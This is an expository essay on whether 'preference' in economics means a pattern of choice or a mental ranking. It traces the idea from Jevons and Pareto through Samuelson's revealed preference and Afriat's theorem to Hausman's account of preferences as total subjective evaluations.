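# What a preference is: a disposition to choose or an evaluative ranking

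## How "preference" came to mean two things in economics

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a relation between alternatives, as when a person prefers x to y. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, and many also judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Machine-learning researchers who fit models to people's choices between two answers also call what they estimate preferences. These groups share a word and much of the same mathematics, but they disagree about what must be true of a person for her to have a preference.

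Suppose Ana can have soup or salad at a canteen, and she takes the soup. On the choice reading of "preference", Ana prefers soup to salad if she chooses soup over salad, or would if offered both. Anyone in the queue could confirm that she chose the soup. On the evaluative reading, her preference is a mental state, her ranking of soup above salad, which helps cause her to choose the soup.

The two descriptions usually agree, so nobody needs to tell them apart. They differ if Ana takes the soup out of habit, without comparing anything, or if she mistakes it for a stew. She has still chosen soup over salad, though she may not rank it higher. The readings also differ over explanation. "She took the soup because she prefers it" gives a cause if the preference is a ranking, but is circular if the preference is simply the choice. A caterer deciding how many bowls to fill can use either reading,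 but one who wants to serve people what they like needs to know their rankings, and the number of bowls taken is only indirect evidence of those.

### Orderings and the numbers that represent them

The formal theory starts from a set of alternatives and a relation between pairs of them. A menu is the subset available to a person on one occasion. In the standard treatment, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the basic relation is weak preference, written x ≽ y, meaning that for this person x is at least as good as y. This relation defines the other two. She strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and she is indifferent between them (x ∼ y) when both hold.

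Economists usually impose two conditions on preferences. The first, completeness, requires that for any two alternatives, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. This rules out gaps in the ranking. Someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda has no ranking of the pair, which is different from being indifferent and thinking them equally bad. Other gaps are harmless, since a diner who knows which of five dishes she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

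Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, poses a problem for this requirement. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next yet clearly prefer the first to the last. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument works only if she will keep paying for swaps no matter how much she has already spent, which a critic can deny.

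A utility function u gives each alternative a number. It represents a person's preferences when u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. If Ana ranks soup above salad and salad above a sandwich, all three columns of numbers below represent her preferences.

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 3 | 100 | −1 |
| Salad | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Sandwich | 1 | 1 | −50 |

Under u the two steps are equal. Under v the step from salad up to soup is 98 times as large as the step from sandwich up to salad, and under w it is 1/48 as large. We learn nothing about Ana from these differences, because the three functions agree on every comparison she makes. More generally, if u represents an ordering, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing function f. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it represents only the order of the options.

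For a finite set, the two conditions guarantee such numbers because each alternative can be scored by counting the alternatives it is at least as good as, itself included. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x scores at least as high as y. If x ≽ y fails, completeness gives y ≻ x, and y scores strictly higher because its count includes everything counted for x, plus y itself. Ana's scores are 3, 2 and 1.

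When the set of options is infinite, a complete and transitive ordering may have no real-valued function that represents it. One example is the ordering of a person who ranks bundles by the amount of bread and looks at the wine only to break ties. Moscati (2005), in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*, credits Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen with bringing such cases to economists' attention in 1954. In the same year, Gérard Debreu specified further assumptions under which a continuous utility function exists. His result is a representation theorem, which Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe as establishing equivalences between statements about a relation, which theorists typically interpret as preference, and statements about numbers, which they typically interpret as utility.

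The proofs don't depend on that interpretation. They hold whether x ≽ y means "Ana would take x from a menu of x and y" or "Ana judges x at least as good as y". They also hold if the relation describes a disposition, which is a standing property that shows itself under certain conditions, as sugar's solubility does in water. Ana may be disposed to choose soup even while she is asleep and no soup is available. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, reports a proposal of this kind, that a person with certain beliefs prefers x to y if she is disposed to choose x over y when certain circumstances occur.

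### From pleasure to an ordering

The first mathematical economists did not face this ambiguity, because they took preference to follow from pleasure, so a person preferred x to y if x gave her more pleasure. Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), set out to treat economics as "a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain". In an 1866 paper he had already defined the amount of a feeling as the area under a curve that plots its intensity against its duration. He assumed that a good's marginal utility, the utility of a small extra unit, falls as a person has more of that good and does not depend on how much she has of anything else. From this he derived that trade settles only when, for each trader, the ratio of the two goods' marginal utilities equals the ratio at which the goods exchange.

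In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth went further and proposed a unit of pleasure, the smallest increment a person can perceive. He took it as a first principle, which nobody could prove, that all such increments are equal. To compare the happiness of different people, he added a rule that anyone who enjoys one unit of intensity for one unit of time is to "count for one". He imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment. He admitted that the units of pleasure are hard to tell apart, but thought it enough that we can observe more of them here and fewer there.

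Historians have qualified the usual description of this period as the age of "cardinal" utility, in which numbers measure more than order. Moscati (2011) argues that Jevons and his contemporaries understood measurement in an older sense, as the ratio of a thing to a unit, which fits neither of the modern categories, cardinal and ordinal. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, draws on work by Harro Maas to argue that Jevons thought of pleasures and pains as forces that move the will automatically, as weights move a balance. If so, even the theory of pleasure had less to do with a person's considered ranking than its vocabulary suggests.

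In the 1890s economists realized that they had no way to measure utility. Irving Fisher tried in 1892 to derive a measure from people's economic choices, but his method worked only if the utility of each good was independent of the others. Vilfredo Pareto, writing after 1900, stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity. He saw that consumer theory needed only a scale of preferences, on which utility numbers indicate rank and any strictly increasing renumbering preserves the ranking.

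An example shows what economists had to give up. Suppose the function xy represents a person's preferences over x loaves of bread and y pats of butter. The functions x²y² and ln x + ln y represent the same preferences, since squaring and taking logarithms both preserve the order of positive numbers. The marginal utility of bread is y under the first function, 2xy² under the second and 1/x under the third. As she gets more bread, its marginal utility therefore stays constant, rises or falls depending on which function the economist chooses. This means that diminishing marginal utility, on which Jevons had relied, is not a fact about her preference ordering. Nor is the independence of bread and butter, since the marginal utility of bread depends on the amount of butter under the product but not under the logarithmic function.

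Pareto did not hold strictly to his own discovery and kept appealing to diminishing marginal utility. More important for the later history, he moved away from measurable pleasure in two ways. In 1900, according to Moscati's history, he outlined a theory that would set utility aside and start from observable choices. In the *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), he mostly kept utility but treated it as a ranking. These two approaches were precursors of the two readings of "preference". Eugen Slutsky, who built on the *Manual*, was similarly ambivalent. He began his 1915 article by demanding an economics "completely independent of psychological assumptions" and ended it, as Hands points out, by asking economists to reconnect utility with psychology.

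John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen tried in 1934 to clear up what Pareto had left inconsistent. They gave up marginal utility, arguing that "if total utility is not quantitatively definable, neither is marginal utility", and replaced it with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that just makes up for the loss of a small unit of another. In the bread and butter example, this rate is the ratio of the two marginal utilities, and all three functions give the same value, y/x. Someone with two loaves and six pats of butter would need butter at a rate of three pats per loaf to make up for a small loss of bread. At three loaves and four pats, a bundle she likes exactly as much, the rate has dropped to four thirds. An economist could in principle find these rates by offering her trades, without needing a unit of pleasure.

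Hicks and Allen then showed how demand depends on prices and income, and separated the two effects of a price rise, which makes other goods relatively cheaper and leaves the buyer poorer. They needed the rate of substitution to fall as a person gets more of a good, as it does in the example. Their only support for this was that experience does not contradict it. Commentators disagree about what kind of preference they had in mind. Moscati classes the 1934 paper as behaviourist because its basic notion is observable and does not refer to utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their concept kept its psychological content because they supposed people act purposefully and have real mental evaluations. Hicks returned to ordinal utility in *Value and Capital* (1939), where he derived the same results more simply.

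Lionel Robbins, whose *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* first appeared in 1932, rejected the comparisons between people that Edgeworth had needed to add up happiness across a population. Robbins argued that introspection gives A no access to B's mind, so A cannot compare B's satisfaction with his own. This undercut arguments for redistribution that depend on an extra pound doing more for a poor person than for a rich one. But he still thought we know by introspection that "individuals can arrange their preferences in an order", and he called behaviourism, the school of psychology that admitted only observable behaviour, a "queer cult". His ordinalism rests on the evaluative reading of preference, and Hands uses him as evidence that the ordinalists did not expel psychology as thoroughly as textbooks suggest.

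Doubts about measurable utility were common by the end of the nineteenth century, but ordinal theory became standard only in the late 1930s. Moscati attributes the delay to economists' unwillingness to adopt a more realistic assumption until they could do so without losing definite results about demand. Before Slutsky's work resurfaced in the 1930s and Allen and Hicks restated it, economists would have lost theorems by giving up measurement. If this is right, the move to ordinal utility was a discovery about what the theory of demand requires. Economists had shown that they could predict purchases without knowing how strong people's preferences are, but nobody had shown that preferences don't vary in strength.

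### Samuelson and the last traces of utility

Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought that the ordinalists had stopped too soon. In an article of February 1938 he proposed to start afresh, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He objected that Hicks and Allen's falling rate of substitution seemed plausible only to readers who still had the old psychology in mind. He also held that utility without its psychological content gave only circular explanations of behaviour. Beck (2024) adds in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson, like many others at the time, worried that a science resting on something unmeasurable had weak empirical foundations.

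Samuelson started from choices rather than from a preference ordering. He required the choices to be consistent, so that a person who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. From this he derived nearly everything that ordinal theory implied about demand. The missing implication was that, after correcting for changes in real income, the demand for each of two goods responds equally to the price of the other. Without this symmetry, an economist cannot be sure that any utility function could produce a given pattern of demand. This did not trouble Samuelson in 1938, because he was proposing to do without utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap by strengthening the consistency condition to rule out cycles of choice.

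Consumers who maximise an ordinal utility function therefore obey the same restrictions on demand as consumers whose choices satisfy the strengthened condition. Economists cannot distinguish the two theories by studying purchases, and they have used both since the 1950s. This largely explains how "preference" came to have two meanings. An economist could treat a preference ordering as a ranking in the consumer's head or as shorthand for what she buys, because the theorems about demand did not depend on which it was.

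Whether Samuelson wanted to abolish mental preferences is disputed. On the older reading, he did in 1938 but later changed his mind. Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* denied that Samuelson's contributions are consistent with one another, and Hands told much the same story in 2007. On this reading, the 1938 article was a real attempt at a behaviourist theory. By 1948 Samuelson was using choices to construct indifference curves, which he had proposed to do without, and by 1950 he described his aim as working out the full empirical implications of ordinal utility. The phrase "revealed preference" dates only from 1948. It suits the later project better, because revealing a preference presupposes that the preference exists.

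According to Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, Philippe Mongin rejected this reading and held that Samuelson never meant to replace ordinal utility analysis. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, examined Samuelson's work from 1936 to 1940 and concluded that he tried conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937 and advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. On this account, it is misleading to describe the young Samuelson as a committed behaviourist, and there is little change of mind between 1938 and 1950 to explain. Another of Samuelson's 1938 papers, on the empirical implications of ordinal utility, supports Moscati. In a passage from it that Wong quotes, Samuelson wrote that his new starting point yielded a theory that "included all the elements of the previous analysis".

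Hands has since complicated his own position in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (2014), which treats revealed preference as a broad framework with several distinct versions and uses Samuelson's archives to examine how he judged each one. This makes it less simple to say whether Samuelson changed his mind, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still cites the article for the possibility that he did.

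Samuelson's February 1938 article is hard to read as the work of someone content with ordinal utility. In it he set aside as unimportant the question whether a utility function lies behind demand, "particularly if we are willing to dispense with the utility concept". That sentence is still compatible with Moscati's dates. If Samuelson's view settled a few months after the article came out, his behaviourism was at most an early experiment, and later economists who took it for a doctrine held it longer than he did. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson said his early work asked why scientists find it useful to relate descriptions of behaviour to the solution of a maximising problem. A ball rolls down an inclined plane *as if* to minimise a certain integral, and physicists find it useful to describe it that way. Nobody supposes that the ball mentally ranks its possible paths, but the comparison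 leaves open whether a consumer mentally ranks the options.

### Three claims called "revealed preference"

Part of the confusion over Samuelson arises because "revealed preference" now refers to quite different kinds of claim. Beck distinguishes between a research programme, a thesis about evidence and a thesis about what preferences are.

The research programme is the body of mathematics that runs from Samuelson through Houthakker to Sydney Afriat, who showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now use such methods to estimate a utility function that fits what people choose from some menus, then predict their choices from menus not yet observed. Beck notes the irony that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying the tools for estimating it.

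The thesis about evidence is that economists should consult only choices. It excludes what people say about their preferences, psychological experiments and brain measurements. Behavioural economists and neuroeconomists reject it, since much of their purpose is to bring in such evidence. On its face, the thesis is odd if preferences are mental states, because we ordinarily learn about other people's mental states from more than their purchases.

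The thesis about what preferences are removes that oddity. On this view, an economist who says that Ana prefers soup to salad is only describing a pattern in what she chooses or would choose. Beck calls this a narrow behaviourism because it concerns only the technical term. An economist may use the term this way at work and still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white, meaning that she values the red more highly. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2008) give a current statement of the view. Moscati reports that, for them, a person prefers one alternative to another exactly when she would choose it over the other given the chance.

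If preferences are patterns of choice, it makes sense to admit only choices as evidence, and an economist who does so will rely heavily on the programme's tools. But an economist can use the tools every day and reject both theses. She may fit a utility function to supermarket receipts while regarding the receipts as signs of what shoppers value. Guala observes that many economists have always read Samuelson in this milder way, to mean that behaviour *manifests* preferences. Houthakker's equivalence is part of the programme, so it cannot settle what preferences are. Philosophers of economics disagree about whether preferences are patterns of choice. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that they are, while Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is an evaluation that takes in everything the agent considers relevant to the choice.

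## The view that preferences are patterns of choice

The best argument for taking preferences to be patterns of choice is that demand theory requires nothing more. Because of Houthakker's equivalence, someone who wants only to describe and predict choices loses nothing by letting "prefers" mean "chooses".

### Consistent and inconsistent shoppers

Suppose a shop sells apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and on Friday the prices are reversed. Two customers, Beth and Carla, each spend 10 per visit.

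| | Buys | Cost | Cost of her other bundle that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth, Monday | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 8 |
| Beth, Friday | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |
| Carla, Monday | 6 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 14 |
| Carla, Friday | 2 apples, 6 pears | 10 | 14 |

On both Monday and Friday, Beth could have bought the other day's bundle and kept 2 in change, but she didn't. If choosing one bundle over another is preferring it, she prefers each to the other. Her purchases violate Samuelson's consistency condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a shopper who buys x when she could have afforded a different bundle y never buys y when she could have afforded x. Carla's purchases satisfy the axiom because on each visit she could not afford the bundle she bought on the other.

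The weak axiom rules out only conflicts between two purchases. Suppose Beth has 2 to spend on a single item. She buys a loaf when a loaf costs 2, a cheese 1 and a melon 3. She buys a cheese when a cheese costs 2, a melon 1 and a loaf 3. She buys a melon when a melon costs 2, a loaf 1 and a cheese 3. She has chosen the loaf over the cheese, the cheese over the melon and the melon over the loaf, which no transitive ordering allows. But no two of these purchases conflict, because when she bought the cheese, for example, she could not afford the loaf. In *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) study consumers who satisfy the weak axiom without maximising any single utility function, and warn that the usual methods for recovering preferences from such consumers' purchases may yield little.

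Houthakker's stronger condition, the strong axiom, excludes circles of any length. He applied it to a demand function, which gives the one bundle a consumer would buy at each set of prices and each income. Utility cannot rise at every step around a circle, so a consumer who maximises utility and always has a single best bundle satisfies the axiom. Houthakker proved the harder converse, that if a demand function satisfies the axiom, some utility function would generate it.

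Afriat's theorem applies to a finite list of purchases, such as a month of receipts, rather than a complete demand function, which no economist has ever observed. Its condition, the generalised axiom, is slightly weaker than Houthakker's. Purchases satisfy it if they contain no circle in which some rejected bundle was cheaper than the one the shopper bought. Suppose Carla returns the next Monday and buys two apples and four pears, which also cost 10. She has bought two different bundles when she could have afforded either, so she fails the strong axiom. But she satisfies the generalised axiom because neither bundle was cheaper, so she may be indifferent between them.

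Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the generalised axiom exactly when some increasing utility function fits them. A function fits if each bundle the shopper bought has at least as much utility as anything else she could have afforded that day. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some such restriction, a utility function could be found to fit any purchases. A function that gives every bundle the same number would fit even Beth's, since a person who is indifferent between all bundles may buy any of them. If more fruit is always better, Beth cannot be indifferent, because on Monday she could have bought Friday's bundle and spent the change on extra fruit.

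The theorem also shows that if any increasing function fits the purchases, so does an increasing function that is continuous and concave. Concave means that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the same mixture of their utilities. So no set of receipts could show that a shopper maximises an increasing utility function but not a concave one.

To construct the function, an economist looks for a utility u and a positive weight λ for each purchase, such that for any two purchases s and t

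u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices).

The weight λ_t acts as the value, in utility, of an extra unit of money on occasion t. For Carla the bracket is 14 − 10 = 4 in both directions, so u = 0 and λ = 1 will do for both purchases. For Beth it is −2 in both directions, which would require each purchase to have less utility than the other, so no numbers work. Carla's fitted utility for a apples and b pears is the smaller of two quantities:

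U(a, b) = min(a + 2b − 10, 2a + b − 10).

Every bundle she could afford on Monday had a + 2b ≤ 10, so none had a utility above 0, the utility of the bundle she bought. The same reasoning applies to Friday.

If both fruits now cost 1 and Carla has 8 to spend, then under U she buys four of each, with a utility of 2. But other numbers also solve the inequalities. If Friday's purchase has a utility of 3 instead of 0, the fitted function becomes min(a + 2b − 10, 2a + b − 7), and the prediction changes to two and a half apples and five and a half pears.

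From the increasing functions that fit her purchases, we can conclude only that she will buy between two and six apples and spend the rest of her money on pears. We can rule out seven apples and one pear, for example, because they would have cost 9 on the first Monday, when she spent 10 on six apples and two pears, and she can afford six and two again now. To predict her choice more precisely, economists must assume more about the function's form than they can infer from her purchases.

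In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to grade shoppers who fail the test. An economist counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The shopper's score is the largest fraction at which the conflicts disappear. A consistent shopper scores 1, and Beth scores 0.8 because her other bundle cost 8 when she spent 10.

### Actual and hypothetical choice

Carla has never chosen between her two bundles, because on each visit one of them was too expensive. If her preferences are her actual choices, she has no preference between the bundles. We cannot infer one from the fitted functions either, since the first gives the bundles equal utility and the second gives Friday's bundle more. An economist who attributes a complete ordering to Carla must therefore mean something other than her purchases. Modern defenders of the view that preferences are choices usually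 mean hypothetical choices, such as which bundle Carla would take if she could have either one.

Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, gives an exact definition of this kind. Eve weakly prefers x to y if, in at least one circumstance, she would choose to receive x for certain when she could have had y for certain. She strictly prefers x to y if, in addition, she would never choose y when x is available. Suppose Eve would order lobster whenever a restaurant has it, and steak rather than salad whenever it doesn't. Then she strictly prefers lobster to steak and steak to salad, even if she has never seen a menu with all three.

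This gives up part of the choice reading's appeal, since nobody in the queue can see what Eve would have ordered elsewhere. Clarke does not count that as a loss, because he denies that economists can observe even actual choices without relying on some theory. A harder question is which circumstances count. Eve might refuse lobster if she had grown up keeping lobsters as pets, but that has no bearing on what she prefers now. Clarke excludes far-fetched circumstances, and he treats a circumstance as far-fetched if Eve's preferences, in the everyday psychological sense, would be different in it. He acknowledges that his definition cannot reduce preferences to behaviour, because it relies on the everyday notion to pick out the relevant choices. An economist who hoped to do without mental preferences altogether therefore could not use it.

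### Reasons for leaving the mind out

The best-known modern defence of the choice reading is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), by the Princeton economists Gul and Pesendorfer. They wrote it in response to neuroeconomists, who wanted to use brain measurements to test economic theories. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that evidence about the brain cannot refute a model that makes no assumptions about the brain, but they don't object to economists taking ideas for models from psychology.

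Slides from a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, use risk aversion as an example of a term whose meaning differs between disciplines. Neuroeconomists trace much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Economists call a person risk averse if each extra unit of money adds less to her utility than the last, so that she would take 50 for certain over a coin toss for 100 or nothing. According to the slides, which statement is truer therefore depends on the discipline.

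The economist Bryan Caplan, in *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* (2006), accepted that if two fields study entirely different things, findings in one cannot contradict the other, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he thought Gul and Pesendorfer took this principle too far.

Ken Binmore, a game theorist, defends the view that preferences are patterns of choice in *Rational Decisions* (2009). He thinks it is a fallacy to say that Ana takes the soup because it has more utility for her, since economists assign the soup a higher utility because she takes it. Critics object that economists do cite preferences as causes of choice. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* calls "revealed preference" a misnomer for the views of Binmore, Gul and Pesendorfer, who do not use "preference" for any state of mind.

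Clarke agrees that "preference" in economic models is shorthand for facts about choice, but he rejects the rule that only choices count as evidence. In his example, researchers spend a year offering Conor different mixtures of Coke and Pepsi. They find that he always picks the mixture with the higher value of ⅔ ln x + ⅓ ln y, where x and y are the numbers of cans of Coke and Pepsi. For another subject, Rose, the weights are ¼ and ¾. Conor therefore chooses four Cokes and one Pepsi over one Coke and four Pepsis, and Rose makes the opposite choice.

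A year of trials per person is too expensive to repeat on a thousand people. But suppose the researchers discover that the electrical response of a person's skin as they drink Coke predicts the weights. They can then test and improve the model by measuring that response, although the model still describes only what people would choose. This is a good reply to Gul and Pesendorfer because it shows that evidence from the body can bear on a model that is only about choices. However, a psychologist's complaint that people rarely choose what they most desire would not count against the model, because the model is not about desire.

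Clarke adopts the shorthand because a model can be wrong about a person's mind and still correctly predict what he buys. He imagines Adam, whose tastes shift with his mood and who compulsively buys kitchenware he has no use for. A model that gives Adam stable preferences and a fondness for kitchenware misdescribes him, but it may predict his monthly spending well because its errors offset one another. An economist should therefore accept the model for studying how taxes and prices affect purchases, but not for understanding Adam's psychology. Clarke sets aside Hausman's objection that preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs.

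The argument works only if describing choices is a proper aim of economics in its own right. Clarke acknowledges in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* that any position on the use of psychology in economics depends on what economics ultimately aims at. His example is a model in which Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. The model implies what she would choose from any menu of the two songs and two gambles on the card. If economists want only this list of choices, they can treat the utilities as a compact way of writing it down, but they need more than the list if they also want to know what goes on in Eve when she chooses.

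The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that economists gain by treating the causes of choice as a black box. According to Beck, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) mentions three advantages. Economics keeps a clearer boundary with psychology and neuroscience, it does not depend on psychological theories that may turn out to be wrong, and it applies to more kinds of agent. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) gives evidence for the last two. People choose out of habit, impulse or a sense of obligation as well as after long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about the details of how people choose. Researchers have also applied the theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preferences are patterns of choice, the theory covers any agent that chooses consistently.

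Beck replies that economists can have all three advantages without the choice reading. They could take a preference to be whatever inner state plays a certain causal role in producing choices, and leave it to psychologists to work out what that state consists of. Different mechanisms could play the role in a pigeon and in a person. If Beck is right, Thoma's three advantages support staying silent about how people choose, but they do not show that preferences are choices.

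Thoma also questions whether people have the mental preferences that the evaluative reading requires. Someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for a meeting. A single ranking of coffee and tea cannot fit both choices. Decision theorists therefore describe the options in more detail, for example as coffee on a morning with no meeting and enough coffee left for a flatmate. On the evaluative reading, the drinker must then have a ranking of these detailed options, and Thoma doubts that people form such rankings before they choose a drink.

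Beck answers that the drinker need not be aware of everything her choice is sensitive to. An inner mechanism that would have responded to a meeting can be part of her preference even on mornings when nothing triggers it. Thoma's argument is therefore strongest against the view that preferences are conscious judgements.

### What consistent choices show about a person's mind

According to Houthakker's and Afriat's theorems, if a person's choices satisfy the axiom, there is some function that those choices maximise. It does not follow that the person consulted a ranking when choosing. Many functions fit Carla's choices, and they differ in which of her two bundles they rank higher. More receipts would rule out some of these functions, but even complete knowledge of her choices would not settle whether she has a ranking in mind.

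Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, consider an observer who knows what a person would choose from every possible menu. The weak axiom then guarantees an ordering, because cyclical choices would violate it. If someone chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, whatever she chooses from the menu of all three will conflict with one of those choices. Rubinstein and Salant then imagine a man who knows what he wants but, because of a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always chooses the option that least satisfies his desires. His choices satisfy the axiom because they maximise the negative of his own utility, so an economist who took that function for his ranking would get the ranking in reverse.

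Choices can also be consistent without reflecting any opinion of the options. In another of their examples, a person receives job candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading any. If she does this with every pile, her choices are consistent, and she seems to rank the candidates by name.

A person whose choices violate the axioms may still have a ranking. Dietrich and List give the example of a guest who, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If the large slice is gone, she takes the small one and leaves the medium. These choices violate the weak axiom, yet she may rank the slices by size and want as much cake as good manners allow.

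Gul and Pesendorfer can accept these examples, because they do not claim that consistent choosers have a ranking in mind. The examples are a stronger objection when economists use preferences to judge whether people are better off. Rubinstein and Salant think economists need mental preferences for that purpose, since it would be absurd to treat the choices of the man who minimises his own utility as a guide to his well-being. Clarke defends the choice reading only for economics as a descriptive science, not for judgements of policy.

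## The view that preferences are total evaluations

Economists who think that preferences are mental states still have to say which mental states they are. Hausman gives the most detailed answer in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He holds that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations, and that economists are right to use this concept even though many of them describe it wrongly.

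The book's opening chapter, *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four meanings of "prefer". Someone who says his mother prefers yellow roses to red ones is comparing how much she enjoys them. Racial preferences in hiring give some applicants a better chance, and imply nothing about whom the employer likes or admires. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which she chooses. When Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another, she judged it better.

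Hausman groups the economist's concept of preference with Thatcher's. Evaluations can be partial. Thatcher might have objected to government provision of health care on ideological grounds but favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political grounds. To reach a total evaluation, she would have had to decide how much each consideration counted.

### From five axioms to a definition

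Hausman's method is to ask what preferences would have to be like for economists' assumptions about them to be true. He finds five assumptions at work. The first two are completeness and transitivity, usually the only ones that textbooks list as axioms. The other three are:

3. Context independence: an agent's preference between x and y does not change with the context or with what else is on offer.
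4. Stability: her preferences stay largely the same over the period an economist is studying.
5. Choice determination: if she knows what is feasible, she never chooses an alternative when she prefers another feasible one, and if she prefers one to all the rest, she chooses it.

He does not think these axioms are true of people in general. They may be reasonable exaggerations for someone buying a car, who has a short list, knows the models on it and is unlikely to change her mind that week. The axioms also do not define preference, since a person with gaps in her ranking still has preferences. They restrict the concept more loosely, by requiring preferences to be the kind of thing that the axioms *could* be true of.

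The first three axioms are about rankings, so preferences are comparative. This distinguishes them from desires, since Jill can desire both the soup and the salad but cannot prefer each to the other.

The claim that preferences are total evaluations follows from choice determination. Suppose Jill would enjoy a concert more than a visit to her uncle, but visits him because she promised to. If her preferences covered only enjoyment, she would prefer the concert and choose the visit, contrary to the fifth axiom. Her ranking must therefore reflect the promise and everything else that affects her choice, except her beliefs and the constraints she faces. Hausman writes in the chapter *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* that "nothing competes with preferences in determining choices".

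The fifth axiom also supports calling preferences "subjective", because it applies only to what the agent knows. Jill ranks the concert and the visit as she understands them. If she wrongly believes that her uncle is away, she may go to the concert even though she would rather see him.

Hausman finds it harder to justify the word "evaluation". A person might have a complete and transitive ranking that takes in everything relevant simply because she has what Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls "a remarkably finely tuned gut". He finds it more plausible that anyone with such a ranking would have reached it by somehow weighing the competing considerations. But he thinks nobody has a ranking like this, which is why he calls the axioms idealisations. The argument therefore shows how an ideal agent would probably arrive at her preferences, but much less about how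 ordinary people arrive at the patchy rankings they have.

### How finely to describe the alternatives

Many people prefer bread to cereal for breakfast when there is butter in the house, and cereal to bread when there isn't. This seems to refute context independence, since their preference changes with the context. Hausman responds by counting bread when butter is available and bread when it isn't as two alternatives. A single ranking then covers every morning, with buttered bread first, cereal second and dry bread last.

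Other choices require splitting the alternatives much further. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has eaten a large dinner, is on a diet or has an upset stomach, and on whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his elegant suit. Each of these factors divides the alternatives again. Hausman concludes that Jack has no preference between one scoop and two as such. To satisfy the axioms, he would have to rank complete states of the world that differ only in how many scoops he eats.

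Nobody has compared complete states of the world, and Hausman regards the assumption that people do so as one more idealisation. In practice, an economist can stop drawing finer distinctions between options once the remaining differences in context don't affect the choice she is studying. Thoma doubts that people rank such detailed options. Hausman similarly replies that, to predict whether she drinks coffee or tea, it may be enough to distinguish mornings when she needs to stay calm from mornings when she doesn't.

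Hausman argues in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter in the second edition of his book on the methods of economics, that if options are described finely enough, the transitivity axiom no longer excludes anything. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, which violates transitivity. Now let x₁ be "x when the alternative is y" and x₂ be "x when the alternative is z". Jack prefers x₁ to y, y to z and z to x₂, which doesn't violate transitivity. Anyone accused of intransitivity can redescribe the options in this way.

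For transitivity to constrain preferences again, someone must say when two descriptions pick out the same alternative. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The presence of butter passes this test, but the mere fact that z was the other option usually does not. If Broome is right, transitivity doesn't constrain preferences until economists add assumptions about what people should care about, although they like to think that their theory of rationality is purely formal and needs no such assumptions.

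### What a total ranking includes

In ordinary speech Jill could say, "I'd prefer to go to the concert, but I promised my uncle." Her preference and her promise are then separate influences on what she does. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, calls preferences of this everyday kind "overall" rather than total. Other considerations can compete with an overall evaluation, even a weighty one, but not with a total evaluation. On Hausman's account preferences are total, so Jill prefers to visit her uncle, and Sen must be mistaken that people can choose against their preferences. Hausman accepts that most non-economists think of preferences differently, but he says economists may redefine the word as long as the new definition fits what they do with it.

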